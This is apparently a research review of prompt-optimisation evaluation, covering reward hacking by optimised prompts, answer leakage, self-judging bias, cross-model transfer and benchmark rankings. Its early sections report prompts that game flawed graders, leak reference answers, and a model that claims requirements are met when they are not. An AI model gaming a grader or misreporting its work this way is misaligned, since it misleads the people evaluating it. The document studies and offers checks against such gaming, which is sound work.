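Gaming is often easy to see in the text of the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the task model had to link words through common phrases and then criticise its own links. The grader also read the criticism, so honest criticism lowered the score. Prompts that exploited the flaw typically included an instruction to present every link as valid.

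Across the three tasks, prompts that caused frequent gaming usually described the exploit clearly. When a language model deleted those descriptions, the measured reward fell and the true reward rose, so deletion is useful both for testing whether a prompt causes gaming and for repairing it.

However, the conditions made exploits easier to detect. In most runs, the meta-model had explicit instructions to look for exploits, because the models seemed to avoid suggesting them, and the model that did the deleting had a known exploit to remove. Inspecting a prompt can also miss a fault that the task model already has, because the prompt doesn't need to mention it. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism. A self-referential search could hide a shared fault in the same way.

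### Answers that leak without an instruction to copy

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, found gaming that was harder to see. Their system, AGOPS, optimises a guideline for writing prompts. GPT-4.1-mini receives the guideline, an incomplete question and the reference answer, which stands in for what a real user would know, and writes a complete prompt. A solver, either GPT-4.1-mini again or Qwen3 32B, answers from that prompt alone. GPT-5.2 revises the guideline.

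The easiest way to raise the solver's score is to put the answer in the prompt. Without a constraint, the search drifted towards guidelines under which the writer happened to leak the answer, although none contained an explicit instruction to copy. Someone who read only the guideline could therefore miss the problem.

Richter and colleagues added a leakage score based on sequences of six characters:

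$$\lambda = \frac{\text{answer sequences that appear in the prompt but not in the question}}{\text{answer sequences that do not appear in the question}}$$

If the answer contains 100 sequences that are not in the question, and 35 of them appear in the prompt, the score is 0.35. The limit for each data set is the 99th percentile of scores for well-specified prompts, so at most about 1% of legitimate prompts would fail. The limits ranged from 0.25 for coding to 0.45 for GSM8K. The writer gets up to eight attempts, and if all of them fail, the solver receives the original question.

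A threshold chosen this way controls false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector catches most leaks. The detector misses paraphrases and hints that narrow the possible answers. It also misses bare conclusions shorter than six characters, such as "42", so Richter and colleagues also rejected prompts containing phrases such as "The final answer is". On the medical questions, this raised the share of rejected prompts from 6.7% to 18.0%.

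Richter and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1-mini to reconstruct the reference answer from the prompt. On the maths and medical questions, but not on coding, the constrained prompts revealed no more than well-specified ones. Under the published coding guideline, the writer must still describe "the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer". With these prompts, 87.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's programs passed, compared with 77.0% with the benchmark's full task descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute the gap to details that the tests require but the descriptions omit. Their examples do omit such details, but spelling out the reference algorithm in the prompt could also raise the score.

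### An inspection routine

The following checks use the seed prompt, the winning prompt and the stored outputs from both.

1. Read each line of the winning prompt and ask whether someone who didn't know the scoring rule would want it. Delete the suspicious lines and run the prompt again. If the measured score falls but an independent measure of quality doesn't, those lines were probably gaming the score.
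2. Search for reference answers, phrases specific to the test and lines aimed at the grader. The eight-word overlap check finds copied questions, and a reconstruction test can find some paraphrased answers. An order to finish by confirming that every requirement is met is also suspicious. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model trained against a judge increasingly made such claims even when the required explanation was missing. Regrading the answers with instructions to ignore the claims lowered their scores. If the winning text produces other prompts, search those as well.
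3. Count outputs that are empty, unreadable or scored by default, which would have exposed the placeholder rubric. Wahi also recommends canary cases, test items that no honest system can pass. A pass on one of them suggests that the system has found the answer key.
4. Have a judge from an unrelated model family rescore the stored outputs from both prompts. People should mark a random sample without knowing which prompt produced each output.
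5. Compare gains instead of score levels, because judges differ in strictness.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives an example of the last two checks. A model had trained on counselling conversations, with a reward model scoring its answers. Three judges then rated the same conversations. Their average ratings peaked at different levels, from 3.69 to 3.90, but all three later fell, by 0.31 to 0.54 points.

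### When one judge reports +10 and another +3

Suppose the task model also judges its own answers to 200 test questions. It passes 60% of the answers written under the seed prompt and 70% of those written under the winning prompt, while an outside judge passes 58% and 61% of the same answers. The gain is 10 points by the model's own grading and 3 points by the outside judge's.

The 7-point gap might be noise. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the change in the outside judge's score from the change in the model's own score. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the gap has a standard error of 4.2 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +15. With 800 questions, the interval would be roughly 3 to 11.

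Even a gap that is clearly real doesn't show which judge is right. The same four pass rates can arise in very different ways.

| | Real improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, seed → winner | 60% → 70% | 50% → 50% |
| Own judge passes | all good answers, no bad ones | all good answers; bad ones rise from 20% to 40% |
| Outside judge passes | 70% of good answers, 40% of bad ones | all good answers; bad ones rise from 16% to 22% |

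In the first case, the model's own judge is perfect and the outside judge can barely tell good answers from bad. In the second, the prompt has improved nothing, and even the outside judge's 3 points are false. So the true gain may be smaller than the outside judge's figure. Even a 10-point gain from both judges could be false, since Zhou's wrong answers often fooled judges from three model families at once.

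People can tell the two cases apart by marking 100 outputs from each prompt. In the first case, they should find about 30 bad answers under the winner, none of which the model's own judge passed. In the second, they should find about 50 bad answers under each prompt. The judge will have passed about 10 of these under the seed and 20 under the winner, and that rise in false passes is direct evidence of gaming.

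Evidence of gaming wouldn't show that using one model for both roles caused it, because a search can exploit any judge. To test that, the evaluator can repeat the search several times with the outside judge choosing the prompts. If the gain is now 10 points under the outside judge and 3 under the model's own judge, each search has favoured its own judge by 7 points, and sharing one model has had no measurable effect. If the gap shrinks to 2 points, sharing may have caused the larger gap in the original search, but the outside judge may also just be harder to exploit. Repeating the comparison with a second task model, and having each model judge both its own search and the other's, would separate those explanations.

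## Testing the winning prompt on other models

A prompt can pass every other check and still work only on the model used in the search. To test for this, an evaluator runs the winning prompt unchanged on models that neither wrote nor selected it. Each model also answers the same held-out questions with the seed prompt, so the evaluator can compare gains instead of raw scores.

The results for several prompts and models form a transfer matrix, with a row for each prompt and a column for each model. The diagonal shows how each model performs with its native prompt. If a model gains more from its native prompt than from the others, that prompt has a native advantage.

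In a self-referential setup, a native advantage may come from how the prompt was selected, not from the model writing best for itself. The model's own scores decided which candidate won, and Marchenko and Somov's results showed that selection alone can tie a prompt to one model.

Suppose an outside model writes 20 prompts. Their true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points on both model A and model B, and the correlation between the two models is 0.5. The best prompt for A beats the average prompt by about 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.7 points, on A, but by only 1.9 points on B. A therefore has a native advantage of nearly two points, although it wrote none of the prompts. Because these are differences in true accuracy, the advantage would hold on new questions.

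The pairing contrast avoids the problem by using only native prompts. In a transfer matrix, the model that wrote the prompt and the model that selected it usually change together.

### The chess matrix

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for eight task models on 559 puzzles and tested them on another 559. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move of the reference solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the meta-model throughout, so no task model wrote its own instructions. However, some prompts included worked examples showing the task model's own correct moves.

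For the transfer test, the researchers took one prompt from each of seven models and ran it on the other seven models. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, received prompts but supplied none, because its best prompt was still the seed. The transferred prompt scored higher than the recipient's seed prompt in 31 of the 49 pairs, lower in 16 and the same in two.

The prompt selected for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt selected for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of generating text, helped all seven other models. The gains ranged from 0.18 percentage points, or one puzzle, to 3.10 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.49% to 17.59%. The best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.28% over three searches. The comparison favours Jev's prompt, because it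 was the best of many rather than an average.

The other results for Flash Lite, which belongs to the same family as the meta-model, are evidence against the idea that Gemini writes prompts best for Gemini models. Two optimisers that only choose worked examples, without a meta-model, raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 and 6.9 points. GEPA, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote long instructions, raised it by 0.7.

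Lesort and colleagues chose the seven prompts by their accuracy on the test puzzles, then used the same puzzles for the transfer test. This inflates the native gains more than the gains on other models. Each model had 15 or 18 optimised prompts to choose from. If 18 prompts all had a true accuracy of 33% and their scores had a correlation of 0.6, the winner would score 2.3 points too high by luck, according to the selection-bias formula. Running the winner again on the same puzzles wouldn't remove the luck that comes from those puzzles suiting it. Comparing a prompt's native gain with its gains on other models therefore overstates the native advantage.

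The gains on other models are less exposed to this bias, but if the same puzzles suit a prompt on several models, some of the lucky gain will appear on those models too, so Jev's gains could be slightly too high. The bias can't explain Flash Lite's losses on other models, because it would tend to hide them.

The split of 31 to 16 is also weaker evidence than 49 independent results would be, because it comes from only seven prompts and eight seed scores. A single seed score that is low by chance can make a whole column show gains. The significance marks also need some care, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical outputs in repeated runs and the researchers therefore marked any non-zero difference on it as significant.

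### Native advantage without self-authorship

The effect of selection is clearer in a grammar-correction study, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026), where models had to correct learners' English with as few changes as possible. With human guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 revised the same starting prompt separately for four task models, trying about 100 candidates for each. The score, F0.5, combines precision (the share of the model's edits that are right) and recall (the share of errors it fixes), with more weight on precision.

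| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.74 | 55.80 | 57.56 | 55.23 |
| Selected on Qwen3-8B | **52.28** | 54.92 | 58.52 | 56.66 |
| Selected on GPT-4.1-mini | 42.24 | **57.40** | 58.04 | 58.17 |
| Selected on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.52 | 56.97 | **59.47** | 58.22 |
| Selected on Gemini 3 Flash | 23.64 | 54.13 | 58.36 | **59.04** |

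*F0.5 scores on the development set. Bold marks native prompts.*

Every model did best with its native prompt, although none had written its own. For the three commercial models, the pairing contrast is +1.9 for GPT and Claude, +4.1 for GPT and Gemini, and +1.9 for Claude and Gemini, which gives an average native advantage of 1.3 points per model. If each model had written its own prompts, the same results could easily have been mistaken for evidence that models are better at writing prompts for themselves than for other models.

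Some of the 1.3 points is probably luck, because Karpo and Chernodub selected and compared the prompts on the same data, with one run per score. In the table, Claude Sonnet's native prompt beats the starting prompt by 1.9 points. On two separate test sets, where Claude corrected more sentences per request, the native prompt scored 1.1 points higher than the starting prompt on one and 0.4 points lower on the other.

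Qwen's score fell from 50.74 to 23.64 with the Gemini prompt, and the details suggest that the prompt made Qwen correct too little, not that only Gemini can interpret it. Qwen's precision hardly changed, but its recall fell from 30% to 7%. Under the starting prompt, Gemini had a recall of 53% and made many unnecessary edits, and its optimised prompt was stricter about what to leave alone. Instructions that reduce unnecessary edits in one model can stop a model that already edits too little from correcting anything. The same prompt raised the larger Gemini 3.1-Pro's score from 72.87 to 78.32 on a separate test set.

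Batch size explains some of Qwen's drop in score. Qwen corrected five sentences at a time with the starting prompt and 15 with the Gemini prompt, and larger batches made it leave more sentences unchanged. But it scored 45.52 with the Claude prompt, also in batches of 15, so batch size can't explain the remaining 22 points.

### Changing the writer and the search model separately

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two influences in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*. They ran GEPA on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. During the search, either GPT-4.1 nano or Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and either Haiku or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the prompts. Haiku then answered the test questions with each winning prompt.

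| Model answering during the search | Haiku wrote | Sonnet 5 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39.5 ± 7.1 | 54.6 ± 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 ± 4.3 | 56.0 ± 1.0 |

*Haiku's test scores (%), with means and standard deviations over three searches.*

Running the search on Haiku, the model that would eventually use the prompt, instead of on nano added 7.6 points to the prompts Haiku wrote and 1.4 to those Sonnet wrote. With three searches each, the 7.6-point gain has a standard error of nearly five points. Replacing Haiku with Sonnet as the writer added 15.1 points when the search ran on nano and about 9 when it ran on Haiku. Sonnet's better writing outweighed any benefit Haiku had from reading its own instructions.

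The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection. The model that answers during the search also produces the failures that the writer reads, so changing the search model affects both the feedback and the choice of winner. Sonnet never ran the prompts in this experiment, so it doesn't measure the pairing effect.

On nano itself, the prompts written by Haiku and Sonnet scored about the same, at 41.2 and 40.2. The 15-point difference appeared only when the prompts were tested on Haiku. Two prompts with similar scores on their native model can therefore perform very differently on another.

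When a model writes, runs and judges its own prompts, the most relevant test compares the prompt it wrote and selected for itself with one that another model wrote and selected for itself, running both on the first model. Oved and colleagues provide four such comparisons using the optimiser MIPROv2, and Dumitrescu and colleagues provide four more from ReAPO.

| Recipient and benchmark | Recipient's own prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompt |
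|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, IFBench | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, IFBench | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 53.3 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, HotpotQA | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HotpotQA | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HoVer | 57.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AIME | 72.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LiveBench-Math | 71.6 | 71.4 |

*The recipient's test scores (%) under each prompt.*

The recipient's own prompt won five of the eight comparisons and scored an average of 1.6 points higher across all eight. More than half of that average comes from AIME's 30 problems. The 1.6 points also include any difference in writing ability between GPT-4.1 Mini and the recipients, along with the effects of authorship and selection. In similar setups, I would expect a model to score a point or two higher with its own prompt, but I wouldn't attribute all of that gain to authorship.

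### A ranking that reversed

Testing on a second model can also change which of two optimisers looks better. In PUPA, the privacy benchmark, the task model has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private information. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote one prompt for itself with GEPA and another with ReAPO, and Dumitrescu and colleagues then gave both prompts to Qwen3.5-9B.

| Recipient | Prompt | Overall | Privacy | Answer quality |
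|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GEPA | **93.0** | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| | ReAPO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GEPA | 90.5 | 86.9 | 94.0 |
| | ReAPO | **95.9** | 96.1 | 95.8 |

*PUPA scores (%). Bold marks the better overall score for each recipient.*

The reversal came almost entirely from privacy. ReAPO's prompt sets a strict privacy rule for the outgoing request and handles the answer's usefulness separately, while GEPA's mixes the two aims and leaves the model to balance them. Dumitrescu and colleagues conclude that Qwen followed the strict rule more reliably than GPT-4.1 Mini did.

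The same model wrote both prompts, so authorship can't explain the reversal. The comparison covers only one prompt from each optimiser, and another GEPA search might have produced a prompt with a clearer privacy rule. Showing that one optimiser beats another would require several searches and more than one task model.

### What good transfer rules out

If a prompt helps several unrelated models about as much as it helps the model that wrote it, it probably doesn't depend on a hint that only that model can use. The gain may still be false, because a prompt that leaks an answer by quoting a test question with its solution should also transfer very well.

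Copied answers turn up in prompts that transfer. Oved and colleagues found similar amounts of validation answers in the winning prompts from their cheap and full-cost searches. These answers would have helped every model that received the prompts if the researchers had reused the validation questions for the transfer test. Prompt gaming can transfer too, because a trick that exploits the scoring program works on any model that can follow it. A transfer test therefore needs questions that the search didn't use and a sound scoring rule, as much as the original test did.

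A prompt that transfers well between models may still not help with a wider task. Lesort and colleagues had three models play up to ten moves from standard openings against the chess engine Stockfish, with the seed prompt and with their best puzzle prompts. The puzzle prompts did not significantly reduce how much the models' moves worsened their positions on average.

### What poor transfer leaves open

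Poor transfer often has an ordinary cause. The chess study counted any answer the program couldn't parse as wrong, so a prompt that disrupted the output format would have looked like bad chess advice. Worked examples can also lower accuracy even when the model stays the same. When an optimiser used Luna's own results to add examples to Luna's prompt, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.2%. Flash Lite's strongest prompts consisted mostly of worked examples, which may be why one of those prompts harmed so many of the models that received it.

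Ability also matters because a weak model may lose track of long instructions and a strong one may already do what they ask. Choosing models with similar accuracy helps, but it isn't enough, because models that prefer similar answers can still respond differently to a change in the text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the text given to 11 models and measured how much each deletion shifted each model's preference between answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one model's preferences typically explained 72% of the variation in another's, but its shifts explained only 45% of the variation in the other's shifts. On ANLI, which asks whether one text follows from another, the shifts also agreed less than the preferences did.

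They did not test optimised prompts, and most of the BoolQ gap disappeared when comparing only questions with the same correct answer. Still, given the low agreement on shifts, it is unsurprising that one added sentence helps one model and does nothing for another.

An inflated native score can also make transfer look poor. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented GRACE, an optimiser in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote prompts for DeepSeek-V3, and reports that its prompts transferred to other models better than those of rival methods. But for each task, the researchers ran the prompts with the highest validation scores on the test set and reported the best test result. This selection favours lucky scores, so part of any drop on another model would come from that luck not recurring. On CB, a small set of inference questions, the native score was 100%, so no other model could do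 better.

Before blaming a poor score on a model-specific trick in the prompt, an evaluator should count the unparseable answers and rerun the prompt with output instructions that suit the new model. The evaluator can also check whether the new model is making too many changes, making too few, or ignoring part of the prompt. If Karpo and Chernodub had reported only the F0.5 score of 23.64, readers could not have known that Qwen had started making too few changes.

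### A design that separates authorship from selection

The solution is to have several models write prompts, pool the candidates, and repeat the selection on each task model.

1. Models A, B and C each write 20 prompts from the same failure log, which contains equal numbers of A's and B's mistakes. The evaluator then freezes the pool of 60.
2. A and B each answer the selection questions under all 60 prompts.
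3. For each writer, the evaluator picks the prompt with the best score on A and the prompt with the best score on B.
4. A and B both answer fresh test questions under all the winners.

Suppose the prompts by A and B give these results.

| Writer | Model used for selection | A's test score | B's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 77 | 64 |
| A | B | 74 | 67 |
| B | A | 73 | 60 |
| B | B | 70 | 63 |

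*Invented scores (%).*

An ordinary transfer matrix for two self-referential searches contains only the top and bottom rows. Its contrast is 77 + 63 − 64 − 70 = +6 points, which looks like evidence that models write best for themselves.

The other two rows, however, show that the whole native advantage came from selection. Among A's prompts, the contrast between selection on A and selection on B is 77 + 67 − 64 − 74 = +6, and it is also +6 among B's. To test authorship, the evaluator compares the writers while keeping the selecting model fixed. The contrast is 77 + 60 − 64 − 73 = 0 with selection on A and 74 + 63 − 67 − 70 = 0 with selection on B. C's prompts provide a further check, because they should show the same +6 even though C never runs them.

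Comparing only one winning prompt per writer gives a noisy result. If A and B each answer 400 questions under all 60 prompts, for 48,000 answers in total, the evaluator can split the questions into selection and test halves many times and average the contrasts without further model calls. Resampling each writer's 20 prompts as well shows how much the result depends on which prompts the writer happened to produce.

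In a real self-referential loop, the writer studies only its own mistakes, but the shared failure log mixes in those of other models. To restore this feature, the evaluator can repeat the writing step with separate logs of A's failures and B's failures, giving each log to every writer. If A's authorship helps only with the log of A's own failures, the advantage probably comes from diagnosing its own mistakes. If it helps equally with either log, the wording of A's instructions is a more likely cause.

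## Comparing models that each have an optimised prompt

People choosing between models usually want a ranking, and the ranking depends on who wrote the prompts. An evaluator can follow one of four policies.

1. Every model gets the same fixed prompt.
2. One outside meta-model, which isn't in the ranking, optimises a prompt for each model.
3. Each model optimises its own prompt.
4. Several meta-models each optimise a prompt for every model, and the evaluator averages the scores.

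The four policies can give different results for the same two models. In this invented case, C and D write prompts but aren't being compared, and C comes from the same family as B.

| Who wrote the prompt | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed prompt) | 68 | 64 | A by 4 |
| A | 76 | 78 | B by 2 |
| B | 70 | 72 | B by 2 |
| C, a relative of B | 73 | 78 | B by 5 |
| D, unrelated to either | 72 | 74 | B by 2 |

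With the fixed prompt, A leads by four points, perhaps because B often misses the required answer format. If each model optimises its own prompt, A scores 76 and B scores 72, so A leads again. Yet B does better than A with every optimised prompt writer in the table. In the additive notation used earlier, the lead under self-optimisation is

$$S(A\to A)-S(B\to B) = (s_A-s_B)+(w_A-w_B)+(p_A-p_B)$$

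In this example, the sum is −2 + 6 + 0 = 4. Model A is two points worse at the task but six points better at writing prompts.

Self-optimisation suits a company that will buy one model and let it tune its own prompts, because that sum is what the company should want to measure, but it is the wrong policy for finding out which model is better at the task. An outside meta-model gives every model the same help, so its writing ability cancels out, but any advantage it gives to related models does not. That is why B leads by five points under C and only two under D.

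Averaging over a panel of prompt writers reduces such advantages. Across all four writers, B leads by 2.75 points. If we left out the prompts that each contestant wrote for itself, the contestants would no longer be tested with prompts from the same writers. B would still be tested with A's excellent prompts but A would not, and B's lead would grow to five points. A panel that includes neither contestant avoids this problem.

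### How far rankings move

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) followed the second policy in *Optimization before Evaluation*. They ranked five models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five internal tasks from the software company SAP, labelling the models A to E to keep their names confidential. They optimised the prompts for all five with TextGrad, using GPT-4o as the meta-model. Each search proposed up to 24 revisions and accepted only those that raised the validation score.

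Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

| Task | Test items | Best under the common prompt | Best after optimisation | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
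| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | B (85.0) | D (93.0) | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 500 | C (97.4) | B (97.2) | −0.11 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | C (86.0) | B | 0.40 |
| Text-to-SQL | 56 | C (66.2) | E (72.6) | 0.00 |
| Routing user requests | 158 | B and C (88.6) | B (89.2) | 0.95 |
| Answers from help documents | 61 | A and D (77.1) | A (82.4) | 0.53 |
| Consultancy answers | 74 | C (68.2) | E (71.3) | −0.40 |
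| Extracting data from documents | 96 | D (76.9) | D (79.4) | 0.40 |

*Scores in %. The optimised MMLU scores are missing because the published table repeats the GSM8K figures there.*

The average tau was 0.23, so roughly six of the ten pairs of models kept their order and four swapped. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a model for an application should first optimise the prompt for each candidate.

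Tau exaggerates the change, though, because it counts a small reversal between two nearly equal models as much as a large one. On OpenbookQA, Model A rose from 66.4% to 96.8%, while the other four moved by at most 1.6 points, or eight questions. A's rise was real, but two of the five reversed pairs involved only the other four. On GSM8K, 13 of the 300 questions separated the first model from the last under the common prompt, so that ranking already meant little.

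Model D's gain of 35 questions on GSM8K is much too large to be noise. D has only 8 billion parameters and is the smaller of the two models whose size is known. But some of its gain came from how it laid out its answers, rather than from better maths. The scoring program took the last number in each answer as the result. In one example, D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left after 10 years, but it ended its answer with "10 years" and got no credit. The optimised prompt told D to put the final answer at the end. A better common prompt, or a better scoring program, might have given D much of the same gain.

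Other results need more caution. In Text-to-SQL, 54 of the 56 test items were also used for training or validation, so Model E's jump from fourth place to first may not hold on new requests. In the help-document and consultancy tasks, GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each search only once, so nobody knows how often repeated searches would produce the same winner.

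The outside meta-model, GPT-4o, may also have been one of the models compared. Model A's description (closed, multimodal, a 128,000-token context and knowledge up to October 2023) fits GPT-4o, but it also fits GPT-4o mini. If A was either one, using GPT-4o as the meta-model didn't visibly favour it. Across the seven tasks with usable figures, A's median gain was 4.8 points, compared with 7.3 for Model E.

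### The case for one fixed prompt

A fixed prompt lets anyone reproduce the test years later, even if the meta-model is no longer available. Every model gets the same instructions, so none gains from a lucky prompt search. Developers also can't choose the prompt that gives their own model the best score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated that choice for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. One model, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third when it got its best prompt and the others kept their defaults.

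The strongest recent evidence on both sides comes from adding prompt optimisation to HELM, an established suite of language-model benchmarks. HELM's developers chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations". In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. Two were plain instructions, one added a request for step-by-step reasoning, and two came from optimisers that select worked examples. One of those optimisers, MIPROv2, also rewrites the instructions.

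When each model used its best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt. With each model's best prompt, Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4%. Choosing the best of five prompts by test score adds some selection bias.

| Prompt | Average over six models and seven benchmarks |
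|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in a new template | 61.4% |
| Template plus step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| Optimised prompts | 66.3% |

Nearly all of the gain came from letting the models reason in writing, which needs no search or meta-model. Claude already led o3-mini on MMLU-Pro with the step-by-step prompt, by 79.7% to 76.2%. HELM's prompt had probably favoured o3-mini, because o3-mini is trained to reason before answering and gained little from being asked to. The six models also ranked in the same order by overall average under all five kinds of prompt.

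A fixed prompt can be unfair, but a common prompt that leaves room for reasoning and states the answer format clearly may remove most of the unfairness without optimising a separate prompt for each model. Optimisation also introduces arbitrary choices, such as which optimiser to use, and these can change which model wins. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o by 4.3 points with one optimiser's prompts, but GPT-4o won by 3.7 points with prompts from another optimiser, GEPA.

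The fixed prompt is also cheaper, though Aali and colleagues report that even their most expensive search cost less than $10. But a comparison of six models on seven benchmarks, with four meta-models and five repeats, would need 840 searches, or up to $8,400 at that price. The optimised prompts also added about 1,800 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt.

For most public leaderboards, a good fixed prompt seems the better default, with optimised scores in a second column. Someone choosing a model for one application has more reason to optimise each model's prompt, because they will use the winning prompt.

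### A fixed outside meta-model in chess

The chess benchmark from the transfer tests is a fuller example of the second policy. Lesort and colleagues started all eight task models from the same one-sentence instruction and ran each of six optimisers three times on every model. One optimiser doesn't work with Jev 1.13, which left 141 searches. The whole study cost about $800.

Excluding the meta-model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the ranking was sensible. It solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the starting prompt, far more than any contestant, and it would have been the only model writing its own prompts. The third policy wouldn't have worked here, since Jev only picks moves from a list and can't write a prompt.

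Optimisation changed the order of the top three models but not of the five below them. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model from the same family as the meta-model, gained 7.6 points, the most of any model. It rose from third place to first, passing GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

The model that gained the most is related to the meta-model, which is an obvious reason to suspect that the meta-model's prompts favour models from its own family. The two optimisers that use no meta-model provide a control. BootstrapFewShot (BFS) adds solved training puzzles to the prompt, including some that the task model got right. BootstrapRandomSearch (BRS) tries several random sets of such examples and keeps the best.

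| Optimiser | What it mainly adds | Flash Lite | Luna | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | – | 26.3 | 31.7 | **31.9** |
| BFS, no meta-model | examples | **32.4** | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| BRS, no meta-model | examples | **33.2** | 31.7* | 30.6 |
| COPRO | instructions | 29.1 | 31.0 | **31.9*** |
| GEPA | instructions | 27.0 | 31.5 | **32.2** |
| MIPROv2 | both | **33.0** | 30.1 | 29.9 |
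| SIMBA | both | **33.9** | 31.7* | 32.7 |

*Puzzles solved (%), averaged over three runs. Bold marks the leader in each row. An asterisk means that all three searches returned the starting prompt.*

BFS and BRS brought Flash Lite close to its best result, so a related meta-model is not needed to explain most of the gain. SIMBA can use advice from the meta-model, but one Flash Lite prompt it produced contained only the starting instruction and worked examples.

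Gemini's written instructions helped Flash Lite much less, and Flash Lite's gain with GEPA was only the fourth largest of the eight. Gemini may still write slightly better prompts for Flash Lite than an unrelated model would. Repeating the GEPA searches with an unrelated meta-model would test this. If Gemini does have this advantage, Flash Lite's gain should shrink more than the other task models' gains.

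The table also shows how much a ranking can depend on the optimiser. Flash Lite comes first with all four optimisers that add worked examples and third with the two that mainly add instructions. An evaluator who used only GEPA would have reported no change in the top-ranked model.

Flash Lite's first place isn't certain either. It leads Muse Spark by 1.1 points, or about six puzzles, and variation between runs alone gives that lead a standard error of 0.9 points. The comparison is also biased because each model's best optimiser was chosen by its score on the test puzzles. Choosing the optimiser on separate puzzles would remove that bias.

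### A panel that chooses one prompt

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) ranks 13 models on six video games and uses a panel of five models to produce one fixed prompt for each game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini take turns as the meta-model, and each runs SIMBA for up to 20 steps. The program then tests each finished prompt on the target models, averages their scores on development games and keeps the best prompt for each game, which all the contestants use.

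This takes less work than giving every model its own prompt, and it doesn't depend on the skill of one writer. But all five writers are also in the ranking, so one of the ranked models may be using a prompt it wrote. Picking the best of five prompts also adds selection bias to the winning prompt's development score. Scoring that prompt on fresh games would remove this bias.

Averaging raw scores also gives more weight to models that score high. In the game 2048, o4-mini scored around 4,000 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash around 1,700. A prompt that raises o4-mini's score by 10% can therefore win even if it lowers Gemini's by 20%. Averaging percentage gains instead would weight the models more equally.

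The stated purpose of the optimisation was to make scores depend less on the starting prompt. The researchers optimised two hand-written prompts for 2048, and the gap between their scores shrank by 34% to 63% on three models. However, each score averages only three runs, and each original gap was smaller than its standard error, so the gaps may have shrunk by chance.

In the main setup, o3 wrote the reflections on past moves that every contestant received, and it also took first place in most of the games. It had led in Sokoban and Tetris without this help too, so the reflections don't explain its strength, but they could have added to its lead.

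### What a ranking should state

Readers need the following details to tell what a ranking measures and how far to trust it.

- The exact model and version in every role, including task model, meta-model, judge and any helper such as the one that writes reflections. Reasoning settings and output limits belong here too. In the chess study, Luna produced about 1,500 tokens per move and Flash Lite produced 14.
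- The budget for each model, in calls and in money. At the chess study's prices, the same money buys about 11 times as many calls to Flash Lite as to Luna, so equal spending and equal searching are very different rules.
- The size of each data split, and any overlap between them. The 54 reused items in Text-to-SQL are easy to spot only because Sadjoli and colleagues gave the numbers.
- The number of candidate prompts and the rule for choosing the winner. If the evaluator tried several optimisers, the same goes for the choice among them.
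- The number of independent searches per model, including failures. In the chess study, 21 of the 141 searches returned the starting prompt unchanged.
- Intervals for the differences between models, calculated by resampling both the questions and the searches. The intervals that Aali and colleagues report cover only the questions, as they acknowledge. It also helps to give the share of resamples in which each model comes first.
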